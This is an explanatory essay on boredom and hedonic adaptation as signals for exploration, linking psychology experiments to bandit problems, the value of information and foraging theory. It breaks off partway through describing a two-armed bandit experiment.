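# Boredom and hedonic adaptation as regulators of exploration

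## What are boredom and hedonic adaptation, and what is the problem of exploration?

Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be absorbed in something and failing to be. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of pleasure or displeasure after a lasting change in circumstances. For example, a higher salary delights someone for some months, and then they get used to it. Both make what a person already has less attractive relative to what they haven't tried, so they may be connected to the problem of exploration, which statisticians and computer scientists have studied for decades. In this problem, an agent (a person, an animal or a program that chooses actions) must learn from experience which actions give the best results, and has to decide how often to give up the best option it knows in order to find out about others.

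### Boredom

*The Unengaged Mind* compares psychodynamic, existential, arousal and cognitive theories of boredom and finds a common core in them: "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." It traces this state to a failure to engage attention with either thoughts or surroundings. Boredom requires the wanting as well as the inability, so someone who is content to sit on a bench is not bored, however little is going on.

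Boredom proneness, a person's lasting tendency to become bored, differs from state boredom, which is a passing episode. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) describes highly boredom-prone people as feeling bored more often and more intensely, with a sense that things lack meaning. They also often recognize the urge to do something else but fail to begin anything worthwhile. A study that compares boredom-prone people with others may therefore reveal little about how a passing episode of boredom affects an ordinary person.

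Apathy differs from boredom in that it lacks the desire for something to do. Danckert and Elpidorou think an inert couch potato is better described as apathetic than bored. People more commonly describe boredom as restless and agitated. However, bodily arousal doesn't clearly separate the two states. When one group of researchers induced boredom in the laboratory, participants' ratings of both restlessness and sleepiness rose.

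Fatigue is harder to separate from boredom, because long dull tasks tend to produce both. Edward Thorndike, an early American psychologist, defined fatigue in 1912 as the loss of efficiency that rest can cure. Rest does not cure boredom, and a well-rested traveler in an empty waiting room may be very bored. But experiments do not always separate the two. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, describe one by Helton and Russell, who interrupted a task requiring sustained attention with a rest, more of the same task, or one of three other tasks. Participants who had rested did best afterwards, followed by those whose interim task overlapped least with the original one. Those who had continued the same task did worst. The benefit of rest suggests that participants were fatigued, but since changing tasks also helped, boredom may have contributed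 to their poorer performance.

### Hedonic adaptation

Frederick and Loewenstein's *Hedonic Adaptation* (1999) uses the term for all the processes that weaken the long-term emotional impact of favorable and unfavorable circumstances. Lyubomirsky (2011) adds that the stimulus must be constant or repeated. It may be a lasting circumstance such as a new house, a single event such as losing a job, or a recurring one such as dialysis three times a week. If a feeling fades because the circumstance has ended, that is not adaptation.

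A simple model makes the idea exact. Let X be what a person receives in each period, and let the adaptation level, AL, be the amount that would feel neutral. The adaptation level moves toward recent experience:

AL(today) = a × X(yesterday) + (1 − a) × AL(yesterday)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation. In the simplest version, what the person feels today is X minus AL. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week of values for X with a = 0.5. These values can represent a salesman's daily encyclopedia sales, assuming he sold three a day before the week began.

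| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (X) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level (AL) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling (X − AL) | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Someone who makes five sales on Tuesday feels good about them, but after making twelve on Wednesday, they are disappointed to make only five on Friday. As sales stay at five a day after that, the disappointment fades.

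The salesman in this model still cares about the difference between five sales and six. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish this from desensitization, in which the response to everything flattens. A desensitized or jaded person feels less about both the present situation and any change to it, and typically has little motivation to change anything. The distinction matters for exploration because a shifting level leaves an improvement as attractive as before, while desensitization makes it less attractive.

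The hedonic treadmill is a stronger claim than adaptation. It holds that adaptation returns people to about the same level of happiness, called the hedonic baseline, however far their circumstances improve. Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky (2012) summarize this as a person always ending up back at the starting point. People could adapt without the treadmill claim being true, for instance if the pleasure of a gain faded by half and then stopped fading. Stasiuk, in *Hedonic Treadmill*, makes the same distinction, treating adaptation as the process that produces the return.

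The formula does not require the baseline to be neutral. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that an average pizza still tastes good, and they suggest adding a constant, so that feeling equals C + (X − AL). They meant the constant for particular kinds of experience. If we apply it to a life as a whole, C is the baseline, and two people can adapt at the same speed while one is much happier than the other.

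Adaptation also differs from short-term satiety. Frederick and Loewenstein note that a diner may like kiwi fruit more every year and still enjoy the fifth kiwi of the evening less than the first. Food researchers call the decline within an evening sensory-specific satiety, in which liking falls most for the food just eaten and much less for others. The decline begins too soon for digestion to explain it. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, reports that liking can drop within a couple of minutes of eating. He also reports that people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, so a week was evidently long enough to recover.

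The boundary between satiation and adaptation is not sharp. In another experiment that Redden describes, people who had heard the chorus of a favorite song twenty times showed little recovery three weeks later, which looks more like adaptation than short-term satiation. Redden uses "satiation" for any drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption, and Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, prefer "hedonic decline" as the general name. The duration of the decline matters for exploration, because a decline that reverses within a week produces rotation among familiar options, while one that persists until circumstances change gives a reason to look for something new.

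### The exploration problem

The bandit problem is the standard simple model of the exploration problem. It is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and its player faces two or more machines, called arms. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) describes the basic version, in which each arm pays random amounts around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The player learns about an arm only by playing it. Exploitation means playing the arm that looks best now, and exploration means playing another to learn how well it pays.

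Always exploiting can leave a player stuck with the worse option. Suppose arm A pays one coin on half of all plays and arm B pays one coin on 80 percent of them. A player tries each arm once, then always chooses the one with the higher average so far. There is a one in ten chance (0.5 × 0.2) that A pays on its first try and B does not. A's average can later fall but stays above zero, and B's stays at zero because the player never tries it again. The player therefore chooses A forever and earns, on average, 0.3 fewer coins per play than B would pay. Playing longer doesn't correct the mistake because it gives the player no new information about B.

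A player who overrates an arm will discover the mistake by playing it, but a player who underrates one may never find out. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for programs that learn to act from rewards. A program that visits only a small part of its environment makes poor decisions because it knows too little, but one that keeps gathering knowledge forgoes reward.

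If the averages never change, the need to explore dwindles as the player's estimates improve. If rewards shift over time, the player has to keep exploring, because the longer B goes unplayed, the less reliable the old estimate of B becomes. Amin and colleagues cite an early demonstration by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, in mazes whose layout changed. Learning efficiently there required some moves that looked inferior, even though they could reduce reward in the short run.

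### A simple explicit rule

How much exploration is enough? One of the simplest worked-out answers is the upper confidence bound rule, which Auer and colleagues call UCB1. After trying each arm once, the player gives every arm i a score and plays the arm with the highest:

score = average reward of arm i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

Here n is the total number of plays so far on all arms, n_i is the number on arm i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the player tries the arm and grows slowly while the player plays other arms.

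Suppose two arms have payouts anywhere between 0 and 1. After 100 plays, arm A has averaged 0.8 over 96 plays and arm B has averaged 0.3 over 4.

- Arm A scores 0.8 + √(2 ln 100 / 96), which is about 0.8 + 0.31 = 1.11.
- Arm B scores 0.3 + √(2 ln 100 / 4), which is about 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82.

The player therefore tries B, although B looks much worse. The scores are deliberately optimistic estimates rather than forecasts, so they can exceed 1 even though no payout can. The optimism is greatest for the options with the least evidence. If B keeps averaging 0.3, its bonus falls quickly, and the player returns to A after eleven tries of B in a row.

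Auer and colleagues measure the reward lost to such detours as regret, the expected shortfall against a player who chose the best arm every time. Lai and Robbins had earlier shown that, under mild assumptions, every policy's regret grows at least logarithmically in the long run. UCB1's regret stays within a logarithmic bound after any number of plays, provided rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have fixed averages. If 0.8 and 0.3 were the true averages in the example, UCB1's regret after 10,000 plays would be at most about 150, compared with 5,000 for a player stuck on B. Exploring at random on a fixed share of plays does worse in the long run, because the player keeps losing reward to exploration at the same rate after there is nothing left to learn.

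That guarantee depends on the averages staying fixed. Between the 10,000th play and the 20,000th, ln n rises only from about 9.2 to 9.9, so an arm that has fallen well behind receives few further tries. If it became the better arm then, the player could be slow to notice. Auer and colleagues mention changing averages only as a possible extension of their work.

### What an explorer weighs

The bonus in the rule roughly approximates the value of information, which is the expected gain in later reward from what is learned by taking an action. Agrawal and colleagues write the full worth of an action as its expected reward given present knowledge plus this value. For example, a visitor to a town knows a restaurant worth 0.6 an evening. A new one is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and one meal will reveal which. For tonight alone, the new restaurant is the worse choice because it is worth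 0.5 on average. But on each later evening the visitor can go to whichever proved better, which is worth 0.75 on average instead of 0.6. The information is therefore worth 0.15 for every evening that remains after tonight. It is worth nothing on the last evening, but one further evening is enough for it to outweigh the 0.1 that the visitor gives up tonight.

Agrawal and colleagues note that exact calculation is usually infeasible except in special cases, so agents need approximations. One approximation is the UCB1 bonus, which depends on how uncertain an estimate is but not on how many choices remain.

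Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up by continuing the present activity. With eleven evenings left, the visitor can expect a total of 8.0 by starting with the new restaurant and 6.6 by never trying it. Staying with the familiar restaurant is pleasant, but the opportunity cost exceeds the value of staying. Agrawal and colleagues propose that boredom is the feeling of such an opportunity cost. Danckert and Elpidorou caution that effort and fatigue may also signal rising opportunity costs, though they are distinct from boredom.

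Objective reward is what a designer wants an agent to obtain or, for an animal, the survival and reproduction that natural selection favors. Subjective reward is the internal signal the agent learns from, and the two can differ. The salesman made five sales on both Tuesday and Friday, but his feelings were +2 on Tuesday and −1 on Friday. Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction between extrinsic reward, which comes from the task, and intrinsic reward, which a program generates for itself to encourage exploration. In some of the methods that Amin and colleagues survey, the program adds a bonus to the extrinsic reward, while in others it explores without regard to extrinsic reward.

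Agents also differ in how they use reward to make choices. A trial-and-error, or "model-free", learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value and adjusts it slightly after every outcome. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 0.3 followed by a reward of 1 becomes 0.3 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.37. In tasks with several steps, the learner also counts the estimated value of the situation the action leads to. A model-based learner instead builds a model of what follows from each action and what reward it brings, then plans by simulating possible sequences of actions. Planning is generally more accurate and adjusts faster when something changes, but it takes more computation before each decision. It also can't replace exploration, because simulation only works out the consequences of what an agent already knows and can't reveal, for example, what an untried restaurant serves.

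### Three possible fates

The upper confidence bound rule is an explicit schedule, meaning a stated rule for when and where to explore. Boredom and hedonic adaptation, if they regulate exploration at all, are internal signals that change behavior by changing how attractive the options are. People and other animals evolved these signals. An optimized agent, meaning one that engineering, self-modification or strong selection has shaped to reach its goals efficiently, might keep them in roughly their human form. It might also keep them with different settings, such as slower adaptation, a higher baseline, or boredom that sets in only when there is something better to find. Or it might drop them and rely on an explicit schedule or planning. The outcome could differ between boredom and adaptation, and it could depend on how quickly the agent's environment changes and how much computation is available.

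## How could boredom signal that it is time to explore?

Boredom could regulate exploration well only if it rose when something else was worth trying and stayed low otherwise. Several theories describe how this might happen, and most start from opportunity cost, which psychologists have also used to explain why mental work feels effortful.

### Effort and the next-best use of the mind

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, ask why demanding mental tasks feel unpleasant and why people get worse at them over time. Their explanation is that certain mental processes, especially the executive functions that control attention and keep plans in mind, can serve only a few tasks at once. Someone using them for arithmetic can't also use them to plan a holiday, so the opportunity cost of the arithmetic is the next-best use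 of those processes. In their model, effort is what weighing these costs and benefits feels like, and the feeling leads the person to put less into the task. An older explanation is that the work uses up some physical resource.

The alternative may be as ordinary as daydreaming. *Feeling the force* notes, in describing the model, that daydreaming is immediately rewarding and always available. A hard memory task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so doing it means giving up more. In the model, as *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* explains, the balance also worsens with time because people expect less benefit from devoting their full attention to a task as they gain experience with it.

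Agrawal and colleagues give another reason to doubt the older view that fatigue comes from a depleted resource. Researchers have often proposed glucose as that resource, but some of the brain's largest glucose demands come from vision. If using glucose caused fatigue, recognizing faces should be more tiring than multiplying large numbers, and everyday experience suggests the opposite.

A theory that uses opportunity cost to explain when people should become bored must also specify which alternatives matter and how their value changes while someone works. Agrawal and colleagues try to specify both.

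### Gain and need

In their model, as before, the total value of an action is its expected reward plus the value of information. They approximate the value of information as a product:

value of information = gain × need

Gain measures how much better the agent's choice would be, on average, after seeing the result. To calculate it, we take each possible result, compare the value of what the agent would choose after seeing it with the value of what the agent would have chosen anyway, and average the differences, weighting each by the result's probability. If no possible result would change the agent's choice, the gain is zero, however surprising the result might be.

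Need is the number of times the agent expects to face the same choice again, with more distant occasions counting for less. If each occasion counts for 90 percent as much as the one before and the choice recurs forever, need is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. In the restaurant example, which had no discounting, gain was 0.15 and need was the number of evenings left after the first.

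On this account, a person is bored when their current task has a lower total value than something else they could be doing. This can happen because the task no longer teaches them anything, because they have become less certain about the alternatives, or because the task was never very rewarding.

### Why thinking goes with fatigue

An agent can also improve its later choices by thinking, without trying anything new. Someone who knows all the rules of chess still has to work out which moves are good. Agrawal and colleagues model this kind of thinking on hippocampal replay. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, contains cells that each fire when a rat is in a particular place. While the rat rests, these cells also fire in rapid sequences that trace routes through its surroundings. Replay rarely happens while the rat is running, so it takes time away from collecting food.

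The value of replay is also gain times need, minus the reward the agent loses by pausing. Agrawal and colleagues simulated an agent that had to find a reward in a grid. The agent did not replay on its first attempt because it had no experience of reward. It then replayed extensively, and stopped once it had learned good values for its actions. It replayed considerably less in an easier grid.

They identify fatigue with the middle stage, when replay is worth more than acting. A tired person still has experience to process and needs a pause, while a bored person has little left to learn from the task and needs a different one. Fatigue should therefore be greatest while a task is difficult, and boredom should grow as it becomes easy. The model could also explain why changing tasks helped Helton and Russell's participants. An interim task that used different mental processes may have left them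 free to replay the original one.

The evidence for the fatigue half of the theory is indirect. Agrawal and colleagues say that nobody had directly tested whether fatigue tracks the value of replay. They also discuss a result from Milyavskaya and colleagues that doesn't fit the theory well, in which a boring task raised ratings of fatigue more than an effortful one did. The rating scale ran from "fatigued" to "energized", and participants may not have treated these as opposites. But it's also possible that boredom and fatigue are less distinct than the model implies.

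### A worked example

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the role of boredom with a two-armed bandit. One arm always pays 1. The other arm's payoff starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 with equal probability on every trial, whether or not the agent plays it. The agent has been playing the fixed arm and knows how the other arm's payoff changes, but not its current value.

In a simplified version, suppose the agent plays the moving arm once to see its reward, then commits to whichever arm is better for all the remaining trials. The moving arm is as likely to have risen as fallen, so its expected reward is still 0, and playing it once yields 1 less on average than playing the fixed arm.

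- After one unobserved move, the moving arm pays 1 or −1. The better result only equals the fixed arm, so the gain is 0.
- After two moves, it pays 2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/4. Only a payout of 2 is worth switching for, and it is worth 1 more per trial than the fixed arm. The gain is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25.
- After four moves, it pays 4 with probability 1/16 and 2 with probability 4/16. The gain is (1/16 × 3) + (4/16 × 1) = 0.4375.

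The arm's reward will keep changing after the look, but increases and decreases are equally likely, so on average it will stay at the value the agent saw. The net value of looking is the gain per trial times the number of later trials, minus 1 for the look itself.

| Unobserved moves | Gain per later trial | Net value, 2 later trials | Net value, 5 later trials | Net value, 10 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
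| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | −0.13 | +1.19 | +3.38 |
| 8 | 0.73 | +0.46 | +2.65 | +6.30 |

With five trials to follow, checking the moving arm is a mistake after its value has moved once but worthwhile after it has moved twice. The fixed arm is the same, and the moving arm's expected payout is still 0, but the moving arm's possible values now span a wider range. Only the upper part of that range matters for later choices, because an agent that finds a bad value can go back to the fixed arm. Time on task can therefore make an alternative more attractive even if the agent has no new information about it.

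A longer horizon (more trials remaining) also favors looking. After four unobserved moves, a look isn't worthwhile with two trials left but clearly is with ten. Agrawal and colleagues' simulated agent was also more likely to try the uncertain arm in longer games, as Wilson and colleagues had found in people. This agreement supports the model as an account of choice, but it doesn't show that the people in longer games were more bored.

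If the agent looks and finds a poor value, it returns to the fixed arm, and its uncertainty grows again until another look eventually becomes worthwhile. The simplified calculation understates the value of looking, because a real agent could abandon the moving arm if it later fell below 1. The result depends on a changing environment. If the second arm had always paid 0 and the agent knew it, spending more time on the first arm would never have made the second worth trying.

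### Leaving a patch

An agent can have a good reason to leave an activity even when it won't learn anything by leaving. A bird picking berries from a bush, for example, finds fewer each minute. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, the bird does best to leave when the rate at which it finds berries falls to its average rate across the whole environment, including travel time.

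Suppose every bush yields 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 berries in successive minutes and the flight to the next bush takes three minutes. A bird that always leaves after one minute gets 10 berries every four minutes, or 2.5 a minute. If it leaves after three minutes, it gets 24 berries every six minutes, or 4 a minute, which is the best possible average. If it stays for all five, it gets 3.75 a minute. The bird should therefore leave when the next minute at the bush would yield no more than 4 berries. If the flight took ten minutes, the best average would be only 2 a minute, so the bird should stay longer.

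This rule requires very little computation. The bird doesn't have to evaluate the other bushes, because a running average of its own intake approximates what the environment offers. If boredom followed the same rule, it would set in when an activity became less rewarding than a person's usual experience.

However, the theorem assumes that the forager already knows what rewards patches tend to give. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem*, modeled a forager that has to learn this. In each patch, the forager sees numbers drawn from a hidden distribution, and its reward is larger the more accurately it predicts the next number. Its rewards therefore rise the longer it stays in a patch, while it learns less from each new number. The averages of the patches also cluster around a common average, and knowing this common average gives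 the forager a good first guess in every new patch. Geana and colleagues compare this to learning a trade over a series of jobs.

The information-seeking agent left early patches while the reward there was still rising, then stayed longer in later ones, once it had a good estimate of the average reward common to the patches. It learned that average faster than an agent that exhausted every patch. It also collected more reward than an agent that considered only local reward, but only under some settings of the model. Leaving a rewarding activity in order to learn is a good policy only when the knowledge carries over to later activities.

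The two versions lead to different predictions for someone whose job is becoming easier and better paid. This person wouldn't be bored if boredom followed the marginal value theorem, because the yield is rising, but might well be if it followed the value of information.

### Meaning and attention

In the model that Westgate and Wilson (2018) present in *Boring thoughts and bored minds*, people become bored when they fail to engage their attention in an activity that serves goals they value. This explanation doesn't involve calculating the value of alternatives. People may fail to engage their attention because the activity demands much more or much less than their mental resources can supply. The activity may also lack meaning because it doesn't serve their goals or because they have no such goals at the time. Either deficit is enough to cause boredom, so people can be bored by an easy task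 done for a good cause or by an absorbing puzzle that seems pointless.

One of their findings rules out the simplest information theory, in which boredom depends only on the value of information. Participants found a task less boring when good performance would earn a donation to charity, although the task itself was unchanged and they had no more to learn from it. Westgate and Wilson would say that the donation gave the task meaning. Agrawal and colleagues reply that meaning corresponds to expected reward. A participant who cares about the charity gains more by continuing, so the total value of the task rises even though the value of information doesn't.

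Both explanations fit the result, but if anything that makes a task less boring can count as reward, the equation in the second can accommodate almost any finding. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that decision theories often treat goals as subjective and don't explain where those goals come from. The second explanation would be stronger if researchers measured before the task how much participants valued the charity, and used this to predict how much their boredom would fall.

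A more informative test would keep the task the same and change the alternatives. If boredom reflects opportunity cost, the prospect of something better should make the present task more boring. Westgate and Wilson's model doesn't require this, since the task itself is just as meaningful and as easy to attend to, though a tempting prospect might distract people. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Geana and colleagues in which people expecting a more interesting second task rated the first as more boring, which favors the opportunity cost explanation.

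Difficult tasks that people can learn provide another test. Westgate and Wilson expect boredom whenever demands exceed a person's mental resources. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, boredom depends on whether the person is learning anything useful, so a beginner who loses every game of chess but improves with each one should be tired rather than bored. Someone who has to predict random numbers should be bored because there is nothing to learn.

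### Boredom as a thermostat

In *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025) propose that people try to keep their mental engagement within a desired range, called a set point, much as the body keeps its temperature within a healthy range by correcting departures from it. In their account, boredom is one of several signs that engagement has left this range, along with effort and anxiety.

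People can leave the range because their surroundings are monotonous or too chaotic to make sense of. Trudel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and either won every round or lost every round. Those who felt they had very little control and those who felt they had a great deal were the most bored. Westgate and Wilson varied the difficulty of an air traffic control task and found that people were most bored when it was very easy or very hard. Trudel and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments measure engagement only indirectly.

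Their view isn't clearly broader than Agrawal and colleagues' model, though they present it that way. They describe the earlier model as one in which boredom prompts exploration only when information is redundant. But that model also assigns no value of information to random rewards that teach the agent nothing, so it too predicts boredom when a task is impossible to learn.

A clearer difference is that the set point can move. Trudel and colleagues call this allostasis, meaning regulation that adjusts its own target and acts on predictions as well as present conditions. Someone who remembers a dull lecture may avoid the next one before feeling bored. Allostasis could also explain boredom proneness. A person may come to expect so much engagement that ordinary activities nearly always fall short, and then seek more stimulation without being satisfied.

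How boredom changes as time runs out could show whether it works like a thermostat or signals the value of exploring. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, need shrinks as the end approaches, so boredom should weaken if it is an accurate signal. The homeostatic account gives no reason to expect the last hour of a dull shift to be less boring than the hour before it.

Boredom would lead people toward knowledge they could use if it accurately tracked the value of information, but any stimulation might do if boredom only restored engagement. Trudel and colleagues cite evidence that bored people view more unpleasant images, which looks more like a search for stimulation than for useful knowledge. However, a rough signal of the value of exploring could produce the same behavior if it pushed people away from the present task without directing them toward a particular alternative.

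The homeostatic account is hard to test without an independent measure of the desired range. This range varies with the person and the context, so a researcher who infers it from boredom ratings can explain any result after the fact. Trudel and colleagues propose tracking heart rate, pupil size and task errors alongside people's reports of how they feel, but they say researchers have not yet established which measures show where the range begins and ends.

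### If the brain can't calculate it

The two-armed example was easy to calculate because it had few possible outcomes and we knew their probabilities. A person wondering whether to change careers would have to imagine every way the new career might turn out and what they would choose after each. Exact calculation is rarely practical. Even in Agrawal and colleagues' model of replay, finding the most valuable memory to replay takes more computation than the replay itself. So if boredom does signal the value of exploring, it must do so through a proxy, a quantity that is easier to compute and usually rises and falls with that value.

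Chater, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, in *Boredom and Flow*, describe how such a proxy could influence a decision. Deciding where to direct attention takes attention away from the task at hand. They therefore propose that an automatic process estimates the value of other activities from crude cues in the surroundings. The person also makes a deliberate estimate, and the best forecast is a weighted average of the two. Boredom is a negative signal that shifts the decision toward this forecast, while flow, the pleasant state of being fully absorbed, is a positive one. The required signal is

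signal = w / (1 − w) × (value of present activity − automatic estimate of alternatives)

where w is the weight that the automatic estimate deserves.

For example, someone is reading a report worth 5 to them. They consciously estimate that other activities are worth 4, so they would stay. But they hear laughter in the next room, and their automatic estimate of the alternatives is 8. If the two estimates deserve equal weight, the best forecast is their average, 6, and leaving is the right choice. The boredom signal is 1 × (5 − 8) = −3, so the report now feels worth only 2, which is less than 4, and the person gets up to look. The laughter may come from a television, in which case boredom has made them leave the better activity.

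Chater and colleagues conclude that better alternatives can make people feel worse about what they are doing. In support, they cite Damrad-Frye and Laird's finding that distracting noise increased boredom. They argue that the noise made people think something else was going on. Agrawal and colleagues cite the same experiment as an example of a task becoming too hard. The noise could have increased boredom in either way, so the result doesn't favor one theory over the other.

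Boredom could also depend on elapsed time, prediction error or rate of learning. Prediction error is the difference between what an agent expected and what it received, and the rate of learning is how quickly these errors shrink. The table shows whether boredom would arise if it depended on each cue alone, assuming that a better activity may be available.

| Situation | Much time has passed | Prediction error is low | Learning is slow | Is exploring worthwhile? |
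|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute into a task mastered at once | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An hour of predicting random numbers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A temporary plateau after an hour's practice | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An hour of steady progress at a skill with no further use | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Elapsed time is the simplest cue that boredom could depend on. Bench and Lench (2013) report in *On the Function of Boredom* that people watching for rare events, typically for about 90 minutes, become more bored and perform worse as the task goes on. This is consistent with boredom depending on elapsed time, but people also learn less and less during the task, so the finding doesn't show that time itself is the cue.

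In one simulation, Agrawal and colleagues used elapsed time as a proxy themselves. Their agent ran through a T-shaped maze in which the rewards at the two ends were subject to reshuffling every five trials. It gave each end a bonus of

U × (1 − e^(−kN))

where N is the number of trials since the last visit, U is the largest possible bonus and k reflects how quickly the agent assumes rewards will change. With k = 0.2, the bonus reaches 63 percent of its maximum after five trials away and about 86 percent after ten, whether or not anything has changed. Agents with a moderate k earned the most. This makes sense because an agent that assumes very slow change will miss opportunities, while one that assumes very rapid change will waste trials checking.

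Prediction error changes with experience rather than with elapsed time. In *Same Same but Different*, Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli propose that boredom occurs once a person has minimized reward prediction error, and that it evolved to drive exploration. This would help the player stuck on the worse arm if the arm's payouts were regular enough to predict. But randomness can keep the error high indefinitely. If numbers between 0 and 100 are all equally likely, the best constant guess is 50, and it will be wrong by 25 on average however long the person keeps guessing. A person who became bored only when errors were small would therefore never get bored of guessing these numbers.

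The rate of learning avoids that mistake because the average error isn't shrinking. Agrawal and colleagues suggest it as an alternative approximation, and machine-learning researchers have used a similar quantity to reward programs for exploring. But progress is often uneven. Someone learning the violin may practice for weeks without audible improvement and then improve quickly, so a signal based on recent progress could make them quit too early. Measuring progress over a longer period would reduce this risk but also delay boredom when there was nothing left to learn.

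All three cues also omit need. A clerk learning a filing system on their last day can have a high rate of learning but almost no later use for the knowledge. Conversely, a cue may favor leaving when continuing would be more valuable. *It's not a bug, it's boredom* (Bieleke and Wolff, 2021) argues that boredom biases people toward exploration and that they use willpower to balance exploration against exploitation. A student who has stopped improving a month before an exam may know that more practice will help and still have to force themselves to do it.

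## Does boredom make people and animals explore?

If boredom signals the value of exploring, an activity should become more boring when it teaches little or keeps someone from something better. People who are more bored should also explore more, especially where they can use what they find. Researchers have better evidence about what causes boredom than about what it makes people do.

### Guessing numbers

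Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, ran three experiments with students at Princeton University. In one, 25 students predicted numbers between 0 and 100 and earned more points the closer they came. Each game had 30 predictions and was one of three types:

- In Gaussian games, the numbers clustered around a fixed average in a bell curve. Students could improve by learning the average.
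- In Random games, every number was equally likely, so students had nothing useful to learn.
- In Certain games, the computer showed the number before the student answered. Every prediction could be perfect, and again students had nothing to learn.

The students regularly rated their boredom on a slider. Geana's doctoral thesis, *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (2015), which covers the same experiments, gives average ratings of 80 for Certain games, 63 for Random games and 41 for Gaussian games.

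The Certain games paid the most and were also the most boring. This is hard to explain if boredom follows the marginal value theorem, because people should then become bored when an activity pays less than usual. The Random games were more boring on average than the Gaussian games, even though students' prediction errors stayed high throughout. This fits boredom that depends on the rate of learning. If boredom depended on low prediction error, the Random games should have been the least boring. However, Geana notes that the Random games' position between the other two was not statistically significant. Boredom in the Random games started close to the Gaussian level and ended close to the Certain level, probably because students needed several trials to realize that there was no pattern.

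Geana and colleagues also found that students were less bored in games where their prediction errors changed more. The change in error accounted for 26 percent of the variation in boredom according to the paper, and 58 percent according to the thesis. The researchers calculated this after grouping games with similar changes and averaging the boredom ratings, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is across individual games.

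The type of game caused the differences in boredom, since the researchers controlled which type each student played. But the games differed in more than how much students could learn from them. Copying a number takes almost no thought, so the Certain games may have been boring because they were too easy. By the second half of a Gaussian game, students had a good estimate of the average and little left to learn, yet they were still less bored than in Certain games. Geana suggests that their later ratings stayed low because they moved the slider only in small steps. Having to guess may also have kept them engaged.

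Boredom rose over time by similar amounts in all three types of game. Something other than the information in each trial must therefore have contributed, such as fatigue, the fading novelty of the whole task or a growing sense of opportunity cost.

### Paying to leave

In the next experiment, Geana and colleagues gave 20 students the same three types of game, now with up to 100 predictions each. The students could press a button at any time to leave a game and start a new one of a randomly chosen type. The session lasted about 50 minutes however many games they played. They received $12 and a bonus of up to $7 for accurate predictions. To earn the largest bonus, a student should have played every Certain game to the end and left any other game at once.

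No student played any game to the end, and most stayed longest in the Gaussian games. They left Certain games about as soon as Random ones, although Certain games guaranteed the maximum number of points. Geana estimates that leaving early cost them about $1 to $2, which might be a reasonable amount to give up for a less tedious hour. In pilot work, however, the researchers offered as much as $40 for a monotonous monitoring task, and people still quit much earlier than they would have if they wanted only money.

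The students gave up reward for games in which they could learn something, but what they learned was of little use. Each new game had its own numbers, so the average from the last one didn't help. Geana and colleagues suggest that playing more games might have helped students recognize Random games sooner. But a student could recognize a Certain game immediately, and someone trying to earn the most didn't need to tell the other two types apart. In terms of gain and need, the value of the information was close to zero. Geana and colleagues also suggest that people have a general bias toward exploring because it is usually useful in ordinary life, which seems more plausible.

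This experiment shows that the type of game affected how long students stayed. It doesn't show that boredom made them leave, because the researchers didn't ask how bored they were. They inferred the students' boredom from ratings other students gave in the earlier experiment. The statistics also imply a sample of 24 rather than 20, and the paper has similar mismatches elsewhere.

Geana also tested whether people leave early when the information is useful. Twenty participants controlled an archer who faced seven waves of enemies and then their leader. Hitting an ordinary enemy earned one point, and hitting the leader with a single shot earned 30. The enemies in each wave appeared around an average position, and these averages clustered around the leader's position. Participants had only 150 arrows for up to 245 ordinary enemies. Leaving the early waves quickly saved arrows for later waves,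 which would reveal more about the leader.

Participants left the early waves sooner and stayed longer in later ones, as her model of an information-seeking forager predicted. This experiment didn't measure boredom either. Together, the two experiments suggest that people will leave a rewarding activity to learn something, whether or not the knowledge has a later use.

### Waiting for something better

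In the remaining experiment, Geana and colleagues had 40 students play 72 games with a two-armed bandit. At the start of each game, the computer made the student sample one arm three times and the other once. The student then had either one free choice or six. The bandit games took about 20 minutes, and the students knew from the start what they would do afterwards. Ten would watch an educational video, ten would count the words in an article about mathematical typography, eleven would play a color-matching game, and nine would play more bandit games.

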